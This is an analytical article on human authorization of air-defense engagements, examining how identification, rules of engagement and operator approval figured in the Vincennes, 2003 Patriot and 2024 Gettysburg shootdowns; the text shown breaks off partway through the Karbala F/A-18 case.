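# Human authorization in air defense: what the Vincennes, Patriot and Flight PS752 shootdowns show

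## How an air-defense shot is authorized and what a human can check

Air defense means detecting and destroying hostile aircraft and missiles in flight. Modern forces do this with networks of radars, computers and guided missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count of at least 89 militaries that use such systems. The computers detect, track and label objects in the radar data, but a person often decides whether to fire. Human authorization is a rule or technical step that requires a person to approve an engagement before a weapon fires. An engagement runs from the decision to fire at a chosen target to the impact.

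The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, US Patriot batteries destroyed a British and an American jet in March and April 2003, and an Iranian unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 on 8 January 2020. In each case, people had a role between the system's picture of the target and the missile launch. Whether requiring a person's approval prevents wrongful shots, and how anyone would know, depends largely on what that person can check before approving, which differs from one step of the engagement to the next.

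What an operator can check also depends on where he sits. Operators of Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard system, work in the combat information center, a compartment inside the ship where a large team shares displays and voice circuits. Patriot is a land system spread over several trucks and trailers. The US Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a manual for an early version, describes a layout in which nobody mans the radar or the launchers (up to eight of them) during the air battle. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles in a weather-tight shelter, with a third soldier at the radios. The Russian-designed Tor-M1 carries its radar, missiles and crew on a single vehicle, so a few soldiers can handle an engagement from detection to launch by themselves.

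### From radar echo to track

The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defense (2020) divides an engagement into surveillance, detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapons assignment, firing, and assessment of the result. The machine does nearly all of the early steps. A radar scans a volume of sky, and software picks out the echoes that look like objects. The software links successive echoes into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and altitude, with a number and a label. Patriot operators can switch the transmitter on and off and turn the radar to face another direction, but they do not pick aircraft out of the raw echoes.

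A person who doubts a track at this stage has few ways to test it. He can ask a neighboring unit, by voice or data link, whether it holds the same object in the same place. An independent check uses information or judgment that doesn't come from the picture in doubt, so the neighbor's answer qualifies only if it comes from the neighbor's own radar. If the neighbor's track came from the first unit over the data link, both units are relying on the same measurement.

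### Identification and the silent transponder

Identification means determining whether an object is friendly, hostile or neutral. The Army distinguishes it from classification, which determines what kind of object it is, such as a cruise missile. An error in either can cause an innocent aircraft to be shot down. If software classifies an airplane as a missile, for example, there is little reason left to ask who is flying it.

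The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) distinguishes positive from procedural identification. The Joint Chiefs replaced this edition on 6 April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. Positive identification is based on where an object took off, what it looks like, what its electronics emit and how it answers a radio query. Procedural identification is based on whether an aircraft keeps to the agreed routes, altitudes and times. One that does counts as friendly, and one that strays may count as hostile if nobody has positively identified it. Another method, formation assessment, which the Joint Chiefs gloss as "guilt by association," gives a track the identity of the aircraft flying near it.

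The radio query is identification friend or foe, or IFF. An interrogator on the ground or ship transmits a pulse pattern, and a transponder in the aircraft answers with a code. The modes differ in who can answer:

- Modes 1 and 2 carry military codes for missions and individual aircraft or units.
- Mode 3 is the four-digit code that civil air traffic control also uses. Airliners answer it, and so do military aircraft.
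- Modes 4 and 5 are encrypted military modes, and Mode 5 is the newer. Only a transponder loaded with the right key returns a valid answer.

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with an old key, its body may block the antenna, or the interrogator may be faulty. An airliner has no military transponder, so it never replies on Modes 4 and 5, and its silence is not evidence that it is hostile. A civil code does not prove that an aircraft is civil, because a fighter can transmit one. An interrogator can also attach one aircraft's reply to another aircraft's track.

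The chance that an aircraft giving no valid IFF reply is hostile depends on the base rate, the share of all observed aircraft that are hostile. Suppose that 200 friendly aircraft and 2 hostile ones cross a sector in a day, that 2 percent of the friendly transponders give no valid reply, and that no hostile aircraft gives one. Four of the six aircraft without a valid reply are then friendly. If 20 hostile aircraft crossed instead of 2, 20 of the 24 without a valid reply would be hostile. No display can supply the base rate from the IFF reply alone. Yet the Army's examples of grounds for declaring an aircraft hostile include its "not providing an appropriate friendly identification code," alongside attacking or appearing to be about to attack.

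A person can contribute more at this step than at any other. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) assigns the machine to detect and classify the object, and people to apply outside information and context. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. An operator can compare the track with airline timetables and civil air routes, call the aircraft on a distress frequency, or ask someone who can see it. Crews of the Avenger, a short-range system, commonly identify their targets by eye, but a Patriot crew cannot see the target from its shelter and has to get any information not on the display from documents or over the radio.

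Operators may also leave the labeling to the software, using the automatic identification function on Aegis and Patriot. According to the Joint Chiefs, this function can reduce the crew's workload and speed up identification in a crowded sky, but it can also lead to attacks on friendly aircraft and civilians, or mistakenly protect an enemy. On the early Patriot, the identification setting was separate from the one that governed firing, so a crew could decide whether to take each shot but base that decision on a label no person had examined.

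### Threat, permission and launch

Once a track has a label, the software works out what the object threatens. It can predict where and when a missile will hit. It then ranks the targets by urgency and pairs each with a launcher. Radar can't measure intent, so a person judges it, relying on intelligence reports, recent attacks and the current air-defense warning, which is red when an attack is imminent or in progress. This is outside information, but it concerns the general situation rather than the particular aircraft. A red warning makes every ambiguous track look more threatening, including an airliner's.

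Rules of engagement are a force's standing orders on when it may fire and what it must establish first. American air-defense units work under one of three settings. Under "weapons hold," a unit may fire only in self-defense or on a higher order. Under "weapons tight," the normal status, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free," it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. Moving from tight to free shifts the burden of proof from showing that an aircraft is hostile to showing that it is friendly, so an unanswered IFF query becomes more dangerous for the aircraft. Because the right of self-defense applies even under weapons hold, a crew that believes it is under attack can fire without permission, and that belief may come from the same display that a second opinion was supposed to check.

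Release authority is the power to permit a shot, held at a stated level of command. American doctrine calls this engagement authority and reserves "weapons release authority" for shots by the interceptors that defend US territory against ballistic missiles. The Joint Chiefs separate engagement authority from the authority to assign an identity and from the authority to commit, which means having a unit track a target and prepare to fire. Under centralized control, a fire unit must ask a higher headquarters for permission before each engagement. Under decentralized control, the headquarters monitors the unit and intervenes only when necessary. A unit that has lost all contact with its headquarters switches to what the Army calls autonomous operations, a term unrelated to machine autonomy. The commander on the spot then takes full responsibility, within the rules and orders he already has.

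Asking a headquarters for approval adds a second person and perhaps better evidence, since headquarters may combine radar data from several services and have the day's flight plans. But fire units also send headquarters their own target information. If headquarters has nothing else on a track, its approval relies on the same information as the crew's judgment.

After approval, the process is automatic again. Patriot's control station sends guidance data to the launcher, a countdown runs, and the radar picks up the missile and steers it toward the target. A person can still intervene. "Cease fire" stops further shots at a target but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire", the emergency order, also requires the crew to keep missiles in flight from intercepting "if technically possible." Hawley lists aborting a missile in flight among the Patriot operator's options. This helps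 only if the operator learns something new before the missile arrives, and a crew that has just judged a track hostile has little reason to look for new information.

### Three things called human control

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires at targets that meet its criteria unless he halts it. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army professional-education site, also describes a manual mode, in which the operator assesses the threat himself. It suggests using semi-automatic mode for aircraft in a busy sky and automatic mode for cruise missiles that give little warning. Hawley's early studies likewise found automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, because the software was what he called "brittle," or unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. He accepts that ballistic missiles leave too little time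 for a person to take part directly.

In semi-automatic operation, the system fires only if the operator approves, and in principle he has to look at the track first. In automatic operation, he supervises, and the system fires unless he intervenes. The Army has an order called "engage hold" that blocks automatic fire at a specific target, but someone must first notice that the target needs it. Bode and Watts argue that air-defense crews in general have drifted from active control to passive supervision. They set three conditions for meaningful control: the operator must understand how the system picks its targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around him, and be able to question the machine's output. They also want him to be able to abort an engagement.

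People also exercise control in advance, when commanders and staff decide which speeds, altitudes, headings and IFF replies will mark a track as a target. The software later applies these criteria. The Cove article treats this as sufficient, arguing that a human remains "in the loop" in every mode because human intent shaped the parameters. Bode and Watts, who favor a treaty on autonomous weapons, emphasize control at the moment of use. Their view is stronger, at least for airliners, because the people who wrote the criteria never saw the aircraft, and one whose track happens to meet them can be shot down despite the planners' good intentions. The criteria still set the limits within which a tired operator works, and poorly chosen ones can give him a stream of false targets to approve.

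The same distinction separates a decision-support system from a weapon that fires by itself. A decision-support system is software that processes data or recommends targets while a person formally decides, even if that person approves whatever the screen recommends. A US military handbook on countering drones, as summarized in Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*, similarly distinguishes handling sensor data from being "a system that decides what to engage." By that test, Patriot in semi-automatic mode is decision support. Flipping one switch makes the same equipment select and attack targets without further human action, which is how most of the competing definitions describe an autonomous weapon system.

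### What waiting costs

Seeking approval at every level and waiting for certainty takes time that an air-defense crew may not have. An attacker flying at 900 kilometers per hour covers 15 kilometers in a minute, so a crew that spends a minute on the radio may lose its chance to hit it. The crew is often a target too. The Army expects enemies to give air-defense units high priority, and an anti-radiation missile can home in on the emissions of the radar tracking it. If a crew holds fire against a real attacker, the crew and the people it protects may die.

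American doctrine openly accepts this trade. The Joint Chiefs wrote that a commander facing many simultaneous attackers may have to accept weaker identification and a greater risk of hitting friendly forces to stop a "leaker," an attacker that gets through. Moving the decision up the chain of command can also weaken the defense. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Hawley judged that this in essence removed Patriot from the fight, since ballistic missiles often arrive before permission does. A delay helps when the crew uses it to learn something the display did not show. Otherwise it gives the attacker time without making the airliner any safer.

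Judging whether human approval works therefore requires knowing how many wrongful shots people stopped and how many real attackers got through while they were deciding. Official inquiries mostly cover the shots that went wrong, because a crew that rechecks a false target and holds fire leaves no wreckage to investigate. For the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot first fought in automatic mode, Hawley could cite only anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

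## Why the Vincennes crew misread correct data, and what the Navy changed

Captain Will Rogers III of the USS Vincennes fired at an aircraft that his crew had told him was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward his ship. Vincennes was then in a gunfight with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf. The aircraft was an Airbus, climbing normally on its route to Dubai, and all of the roughly 290 people aboard died. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found from the cruiser's data tapes that its system had held the correct altitude and civil transponder code all along. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed in their endorsements on how much the errors had mattered.

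The crew mislabeled the airliner as an F-14, and about three minutes later several of them wrongly reported that it was losing altitude. Most of the dispute concerns the altitude reports, because the source of the F-14 label is fairly clear.

### Where the F-14 label came from

The identification supervisor may have mistaken a military aircraft's transponder reply for the airliner's. His indicator showed replies only from within a window that he had to move by hand. He set the window on the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared, and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew toward the ship. The reply he saw was Mode 2 with code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. It could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually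 far. Crist wrote that nobody could verify the source of the signal but found this explanation plausible.

Stress explains little of this, since a calm operator could also leave the window in the wrong place. A standing order also made a hostile label likely, because the task force had told its ships to mark every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy." Crist later ordered that rule corrected. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way under that default label even if nobody had mentioned an F-14.

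### Four explanations of the false descent

Fogarty asked for medical advice because the witnesses' memories did not match the tapes. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived in Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed. Drawing on their analysis, Fogarty suggested that scenario fulfillment, the tendency to perceive data as fitting an event one already expects, may have explained the mismatch. The tactical information coordinator, who was calling out the aircraft's range and altitude on an internal voice circuit, was sure it was an F-14. According to this explanation, he unconsciously distorted the figures to fit an attack. Fogarty wrote that stress and distortion "may have played a major role."

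The coordinator's behavior fits this explanation. He used every break on the circuit to warn the senior officers, and toward the end he was reportedly yelling. The timing fits less well, because for about three minutes the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 and still read its altitude correctly. One of the ship's radio warnings addressed an "Iranian fighter" at 7,000 feet, another a minute later put it at 9,000 feet, and both figures matched the tapes. Fogarty concluded that the altitudes reaching Rogers were right until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, some 20 seconds before he turned the firing key. A climbing fighter may have seemed unremarkable at long range and become hard to reconcile with an attack only at the end, but expecting an attack doesn't by itself explain why the false numbers appeared so late.

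Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out only the range, which his listeners took for altitude, or may have swapped the two figures on his console. According to Crist's endorsement, the coordinator's reports had the aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per mile. This supports Fogarty's explanation, because someone who mistook the shrinking range in miles for altitude in thousands of feet would get the same rate. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but its true altitude at that range was about 13,000 feet.

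Rogers argued that his crew had confused two aircraft. Vincennes had first given the airliner track number 4474, while the frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. The computer on Vincennes merged the two tracks under 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British warship HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Anyone on Vincennes who then looked up 4474 would have seen the strike aircraft's altitude and speed instead of the airliner's.

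Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the link because no two aircraft had carried the same number at the same time. This does not refute Rogers's argument, which requires only that somebody used the old number after it had been reassigned to another aircraft. The tapes show that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds roughly two minutes before the launch. His console would have shown an aircraft flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, although its true speed was about 380.

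Other evidence counts against the track-number explanation. The aircraft that the operator called up was above 11,000 feet, well above the altitudes that most of the mistaken witnesses remembered. Forty seconds after the query, the system dropped 4474, before Rogers began receiving wrong altitudes. The coordinator also recalled that the airliner's number had changed while it was still more than 30 miles away, so he at least knew about the new one. But the analysts could not recover what Rogers and his two senior advisers had done at their own consoles, and one of them may have asked about 4474 without leaving a record. Some witnesses also placed the start of the descent earlier, at 20 to 25 miles, which is about how far away the airliner was at the time of the recorded query.

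Dotterway (1992) sided with Rogers in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. She used regression and correlation to compare the altitudes, ranges and speeds that the witnesses remembered with those on the tapes, and concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart. Her sources were the unclassified investigation report, Senate hearing transcripts and interviews with Rogers. But one would expect matching wrong figures whether the crew had watched a second aircraft or several people had repeated one man's mistake. Crowe raised the second possibility when he noted that three others had backed the coordinator's claim of a descent, but perhaps not independently.

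Some of the false altitudes that witnesses remembered may be readings from after the launch. Several witnesses remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, at distances ranging from 6 to about 15 miles. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell toward the water, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. Fogarty used this to explain one air controller's memory, and it may apply to others. The ship taped many of its radio circuits, but the investigators' list of taped circuits does not include the internal one the coordinator was using, so accounts of the wording and timing of his warnings rely on memory.

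### Why nobody corrected the error

The correct altitude was available on several consoles, but not on the four large screens that senior officers watched. Those screens, each 42 inches square, could show a track's identity, position, course and speed, but not its altitude in real time. An officer who wanted the altitude had to read a number from a small panel on his console, and to tell whether the aircraft was climbing he had to compare that number with an earlier one. The large screen in front of Rogers's air-warfare adviser also showed the 20-mile-wide civil air corridor as a single line, drawn slightly off its true center. The crew treated the aircraft as suspicious partly because it was flying three or four miles from the centerline, although this was well inside the corridor.

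Time magazine reported in 1988 that some in Washington suspected the Navy of leaking the "human error" finding to protect Aegis, on which its carrier groups depended. Fogarty's final report gave these critics some support by asking the Navy to reconsider the system's displays, though it found that Aegis had worked as designed. The crew members who interpreted the data for Rogers gave him the wrong altitude, and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

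Rogers had also changed how those people worked together. For the Gulf deployment, he moved his best air-defense officer to a seat beside him, as an adviser responsible for the air picture of the whole force. On the day of the shootdown, the ship's own air-warfare coordinator was inexperienced and had not formally qualified for the post. The tactical information coordinator thought him weak and began to lead in his place. The tapes show that the air-warfare coordinator repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons in the firing sequence, while another operator asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles.

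Under the new arrangement, the adviser also had to report the sea and air battles to headquarters by radio, which Fogarty thought had reduced his ability to judge the track for himself. Crist noted that a quick look at the panel in front of the adviser would have shown the aircraft climbing. Crist also thought that putting an inexperienced officer in the coordinator's post had "in effect denied a double check" on what the operators reported.

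The task force commander agreed to the engagement and told the Vincennes crew to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he could not verify the crew's reports. The request passed through the adviser, the captain and an admiral, and none of them independently checked the aircraft's identity. One officer, on his own initiative, jumped up and told Rogers that the track might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement continued.

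In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, Rochlin (1990) dismissed blaming stress as "in no way explanatory." He borrowed political scientist Martin Landau's distinction between control and management. Control requires correct information and a tested model of what will happen, so that an organization can steer events toward a planned result, while managing means accepting uncertainty and correcting mistakes along the way. Rochlin argued that modern military systems link units and levels of command so tightly, and act so quickly, that errors spread before anyone can correct them. He also faulted the Navy's tradition of judging the captain, which led investigators to ask whether Rogers had acted reasonably on what he was told, rather than the harder question of why he had been told something so wrong.

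Dotterway reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. She blamed a lack of negative feedback, meaning signals that expose a deviation and lead someone to correct it. This part of her argument doesn't depend on the second aircraft, because even if the coordinator only confused range with altitude, nobody on the team had the job of catching the mistake.

### Was the captain too aggressive?

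David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, publicly criticized Vincennes in 1989 for its aggressive conduct, and *Newsweek* made the same criticism in a 1992 investigation. The official record contains evidence for and against this criticism. Vincennes closed on Iranian gunboats at high speed and entered Iran's territorial waters during the fight. Before allowing it to shoot, headquarters asked the ship to verify that the boats were not leaving. But the boats had already fired on the cruiser's helicopter, and headquarters did give permission. Rogers testified that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned toward him.

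Rogers was more patient with the aircraft. He had clearance to fire when it came within 20 miles, but waited until it was about 10 miles away. If Rogers was aggressive, that might explain why Vincennes was in a gunfight when the airliner appeared, and so why he was watching the boats and had to rely on others to track the aircraft. It cannot explain why the crew misread a rising altitude as a falling one.

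Rochlin wrote that the Sides, a less advanced frigate, identified the airliner correctly "in precisely the same circumstances," but the testimony is less clear. Two of the frigate's crew remembered identifying the aircraft as an Iranian pilgrimage flight and reporting it, but the officer they said they had told did not remember hearing it. Carlson judged the aircraft harmless because of its course relative to his ship, an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and past experience. He could have done so while still believing it was an F-14. The circumstances also differed, because the aircraft was heading toward Vincennes and the Sides was not in the gunfight.

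### How the explanations fit together

Scenario fulfillment, confusion between range and altitude, the reused track number and faulty memory are rival explanations for the wrong altitudes, although different witnesses may have made different mistakes. Confusion between range and altitude best fits the coordinator's final reports, because it explains the strange rate of descent. The reused track number better explains the wrong speed. Scenario fulfillment explains more convincingly why people accepted the false reports than why the numbers changed. The displays, the reorganized team and the distraction of the gunfight are compatible with any of these explanations, because they concern why nobody caught the mistake.

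Correcting the altitude might not have saved the flight. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal," but Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Even without the errors, Crowe noted, Rogers was in a gunfight and had very little time to judge an unidentified aircraft that had taken off from a shared airfield, was flying straight at the ship, gave off no identifying emissions and had not answered warnings. All of this was true, so if Crowe was right, a crew that read its screens correctly could still have shot down the airliner.

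### What the Navy set out to repair

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the modified report on 19 August 1988 and sent it to the Navy for action. Fogarty had asked the Navy to reassess the large screens so that they could show altitude directly. He also wanted the IFF listening window to follow the selected track automatically, which would address the likely source of the F-14 label. Crowe suggested displaying the word "ascending" or "descending" beside a track. After visiting an Aegis mock-up with Carlucci, he added that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

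Other recommendations concerned people and procedures. Fogarty wanted Vincennes to strengthen the air-warfare coordinator's position and relieve the captain's adviser of radio duty. Crowe wanted one of those two officers to confirm or reject important reports, particularly any that changed the crew's assessment just before firing. Fogarty also proposed that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with civil transponder codes, close to simulated enemies. This would give crews practice at holding fire.

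Fogarty also wanted radio warnings to include the transponder code of the aircraft being called. Vincennes had broadcast its warnings on a civil distress frequency, but a pilot who heard one could not be sure it was meant for him. Crist rejected the proposed wording because he thought the task force's own revised warning was adequate. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. If Crowe's analysis was right, much of what had made the shot seem reasonable therefore remained in place.

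### Research on decisions under stress

In October 1988 five psychologists told the House Armed Services Committee that the Office of Naval Research and other agencies had done too little to support research on decisions under stress. The Office of Naval Research later sponsored Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a program the Navy started in response to the Vincennes shootdown. Its researchers used a laboratory with six workstations that imitated an Aegis cruiser's combat information center, so they could safely put crews through ambiguous encounters.

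In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) began by testing how officers performed without a new decision aid. The scenarios were crowded peacekeeping missions close to shore, much like the situation Vincennes had faced. The tests indicated that the existing tools served even experienced decision-makers poorly. This shifts some of the responsibility away from the individuals on Vincennes, because other officers also struggled in similar conditions.

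The team built a prototype display with six modules, based on two ways people make decisions. In recognition-primed reasoning, an officer matches the situation to a pattern he knows and acts on it. In explanation-based reasoning, he builds a story that accounts for the evidence. Both can help an expert decide quickly, but both failed on Vincennes. The crew matched the situation to the pattern of an Iranian fighter supporting a boat attack and built a coherent story around it. An aid that supports such reasoning therefore helps against scenario fulfillment only if it makes contrary evidence, such as a steady climb, hard to overlook.

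A better screen also doesn't fix the team's problems, including an unqualified coordinator and an adviser busy on the radio. Seven years into TADMUS, Johnston, Paris and Smith described plans for the program's last phase in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. That phase would combine the aid with training and study the effect on whole teams.

### The Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

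Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea. The jet was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman after a mission against the Houthis in Yemen. According to The Washington Times (2025), the cruiser fired two SM-2 missiles after mistaking the jet for an incoming missile. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reported that a second jet narrowly escaped and that nobody was killed or seriously hurt.

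Janes reported that the Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025, in a package covering four incidents from the same deployment. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarized the 152-page Gettysburg investigation as finding a rapid series of missteps that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet," for a possible friendly-fire situation, but commanders saw the danger too late for the call to help.

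Training is the clearest link between the two cases, although the Navy judged it differently each time. The Navy's summary, as quoted by Seawaves, cited a lack of integrated training opportunities before the Gettysburg shootdown. Vincennes had also left for the Gulf in a hurry in 1988 and missed two exercises that ships normally completed first, but Fogarty still found the crew adequately trained. The cases differ more clearly in equipment. Aegis worked well on Vincennes, where the crew misreported good data, while equipment failures contributed to the Gettysburg shootdown.

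The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* pointed to systemic causes, including the strain that Red Sea deployments placed on combat information centers. Scenario fulfillment could explain why Gettysburg's crew, which had reason to expect missiles, thought it saw one. The misidentification alone does not show this, because faulty equipment can lead a calm crew to the same mistake.

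The display change that Crowe proposed in 1988 would have done little to protect the Navy jet over the Red Sea. The Vincennes crew reported a descent that was not happening, and a screen showing "ascending" might have stopped them. The Navy jet really was descending to land on the carrier, so the same screen would have correctly shown "descending," which a crew would also expect of an attacking missile. Comparing the track with the carrier's list of returning aircraft would have been a more useful check.

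## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in March and April 2003

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The error began in the equipment, which displayed missiles that did not exist, and the crews read their displays correctly. On the Vincennes, the equipment had measured the airliner's altitude correctly, but people misreported it.

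The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, wrote in the public summary of a classified report that Patriot was in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, although a battery could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defense. Limiting Patriot to missiles protected friendly pilots only as long as the software could tell an airplane from a missile.

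### The Tornado over Kuwait

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair flying back from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The missile hit it at 17,938 feet at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, just after the aircraft had begun its descent, and killed both men aboard instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry studied the wreckage, the data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, and exchanged information with US Army investigators. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the board's findings.

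The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at the battery. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* described such displays as digital maps with moving icons for friend, foe and unknown, much like those used in air traffic control. An IFF query got no reply, and the crew launched.

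The software classified targets as anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they were based on many missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent toward its base fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The IFF query gave the crew almost no independent check on the missile classification, because the software had already used the missing reply as evidence of a missile. According to the board, a valid reply on the encrypted Mode 4 would have prevented the classification.

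The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before engine start and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault either, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. The navigator had checked the IFF switches at the appropriate times. The board considered a power-supply failure the most likely explanation, since some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying home with a failed IFF, but a crew had to know about the failure to follow them.

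The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and the board listed this as a contributory factor. The codes would have helped only if the fault in the Tornado was confined to Mode 4. If a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft could not have answered on Mode 1 either.

The battery may have lacked the codes because it was isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its battalion headquarters and other units only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, which had voice and data links to the battalion. The board believed a better view of the surrounding air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

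The crew had about one minute to decide. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. A delay would have helped even if the crew had done nothing, because the radar would have kept measuring. But an anti-radiation missile would have come closer to the battery during that delay, and the crew had been trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system." The training had covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and had not focused on identifying false alarms.

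American and British investigators emphasized different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, found no negligence, and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed the rules as a contributory factor, because they were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft. It also faulted the route planning, because the Tornado had kept to the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but the planners had not accounted for the locations and range of the Patriot batteries.

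*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar view by a different method. Using an approach developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, McCarthy looked for missing constraints between the parts of the system rather than a chain of broken components. One constraint he considered necessary was a second way to identify an aircraft if the first failed. The battery had no second way, so it depended entirely on Mode 4. McCarthy took his facts from the published British and American summaries, so his analysis is not independent evidence of what happened that night.

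The board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a control authority after takeoff, and that the cockpit warning should work for every kind of failure. These changes address the aircraft's part in the accident, but the US Army was responsible for the broad missile criteria, so the British could only send their report to the Americans and follow up through liaison officers.

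### Whether a person approved the shot at the Tornado

The British summary does not give the battery's operating mode. It describes the crew as "operating autonomously," but the Army uses that term for a unit separated from its headquarters. The evidence for human approval is the summary's account of the engagement, in which the crew had a minute to decide whether to fire, could have delayed, and "launched the missile."

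Other evidence makes this less certain. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic." Hawley wrote that commanders took new precautions after the Tornado's loss so that Patriot could "remain" in automatic mode, which implies that at least some batteries were already using it. The accounts are compatible if the automatic setting covered only one kind of target. Hawley wrote that the batteries in the later F/A-18 case were in automatic mode for tactical ballistic missiles, so a shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile may still have needed an operator's approval.

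On this evidence, a human probably authorized the Tornado shootdown, though an official statement of the battery's operating mode would settle the question. The approval added little new information to the decision. The operators had a symbol on their display, no transponder reply and an apparent threat to their own lives. They could reach a better-connected battery by radio, but it is unclear from the summary whether anyone tried to do so during that minute.

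### The F/A-18 near Karbala

Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, listed avoiding Patriot missiles among his top concerns in his last e-mail home, at a time when more than 1,000 aircraft were over Iraq every day (UPI, 2003). He served in Strike Fighter Squadron 195, aboard the carrier Kitty Hawk (Military Times, *Navy Lt. Nathan D. White*).

On 2 April, White's F/A-18C and another were flying south after bombing targets in Baghdad. CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, described the engagement in a report on human control of weapons (CNA 2018), citing a 2005 study by CNA analyst Larry Lewis. A Patriot battalion had moved into the Karbala Gap, in central Iraq, to protect advancing troops from threatened chemical attacks. An E-3 early-warning aircraft was tracking the two jets and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but it labeled them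 unknown and did not link its tracks to the E-3's.

Central Command published a summary of its investigation on a Friday evening in December 2004, more than 20 months after White's death. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command center, which also designated the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the fighting, also detected the apparent missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops the battery was defending. Because they agreed, all three groups became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

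The three crews' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because they were all using the same kind of radar and software. The second battery had made its own detection rather than repeating another unit's report, but anything about the jet or the surrounding signals that misled one Patriot radar could also mislead the next. The E-3, which had different equipment, identified the jet correctly. CNA found that the operator had not been monitoring the information that identified the jets as friendly and had not examined the track before giving the decisive order.

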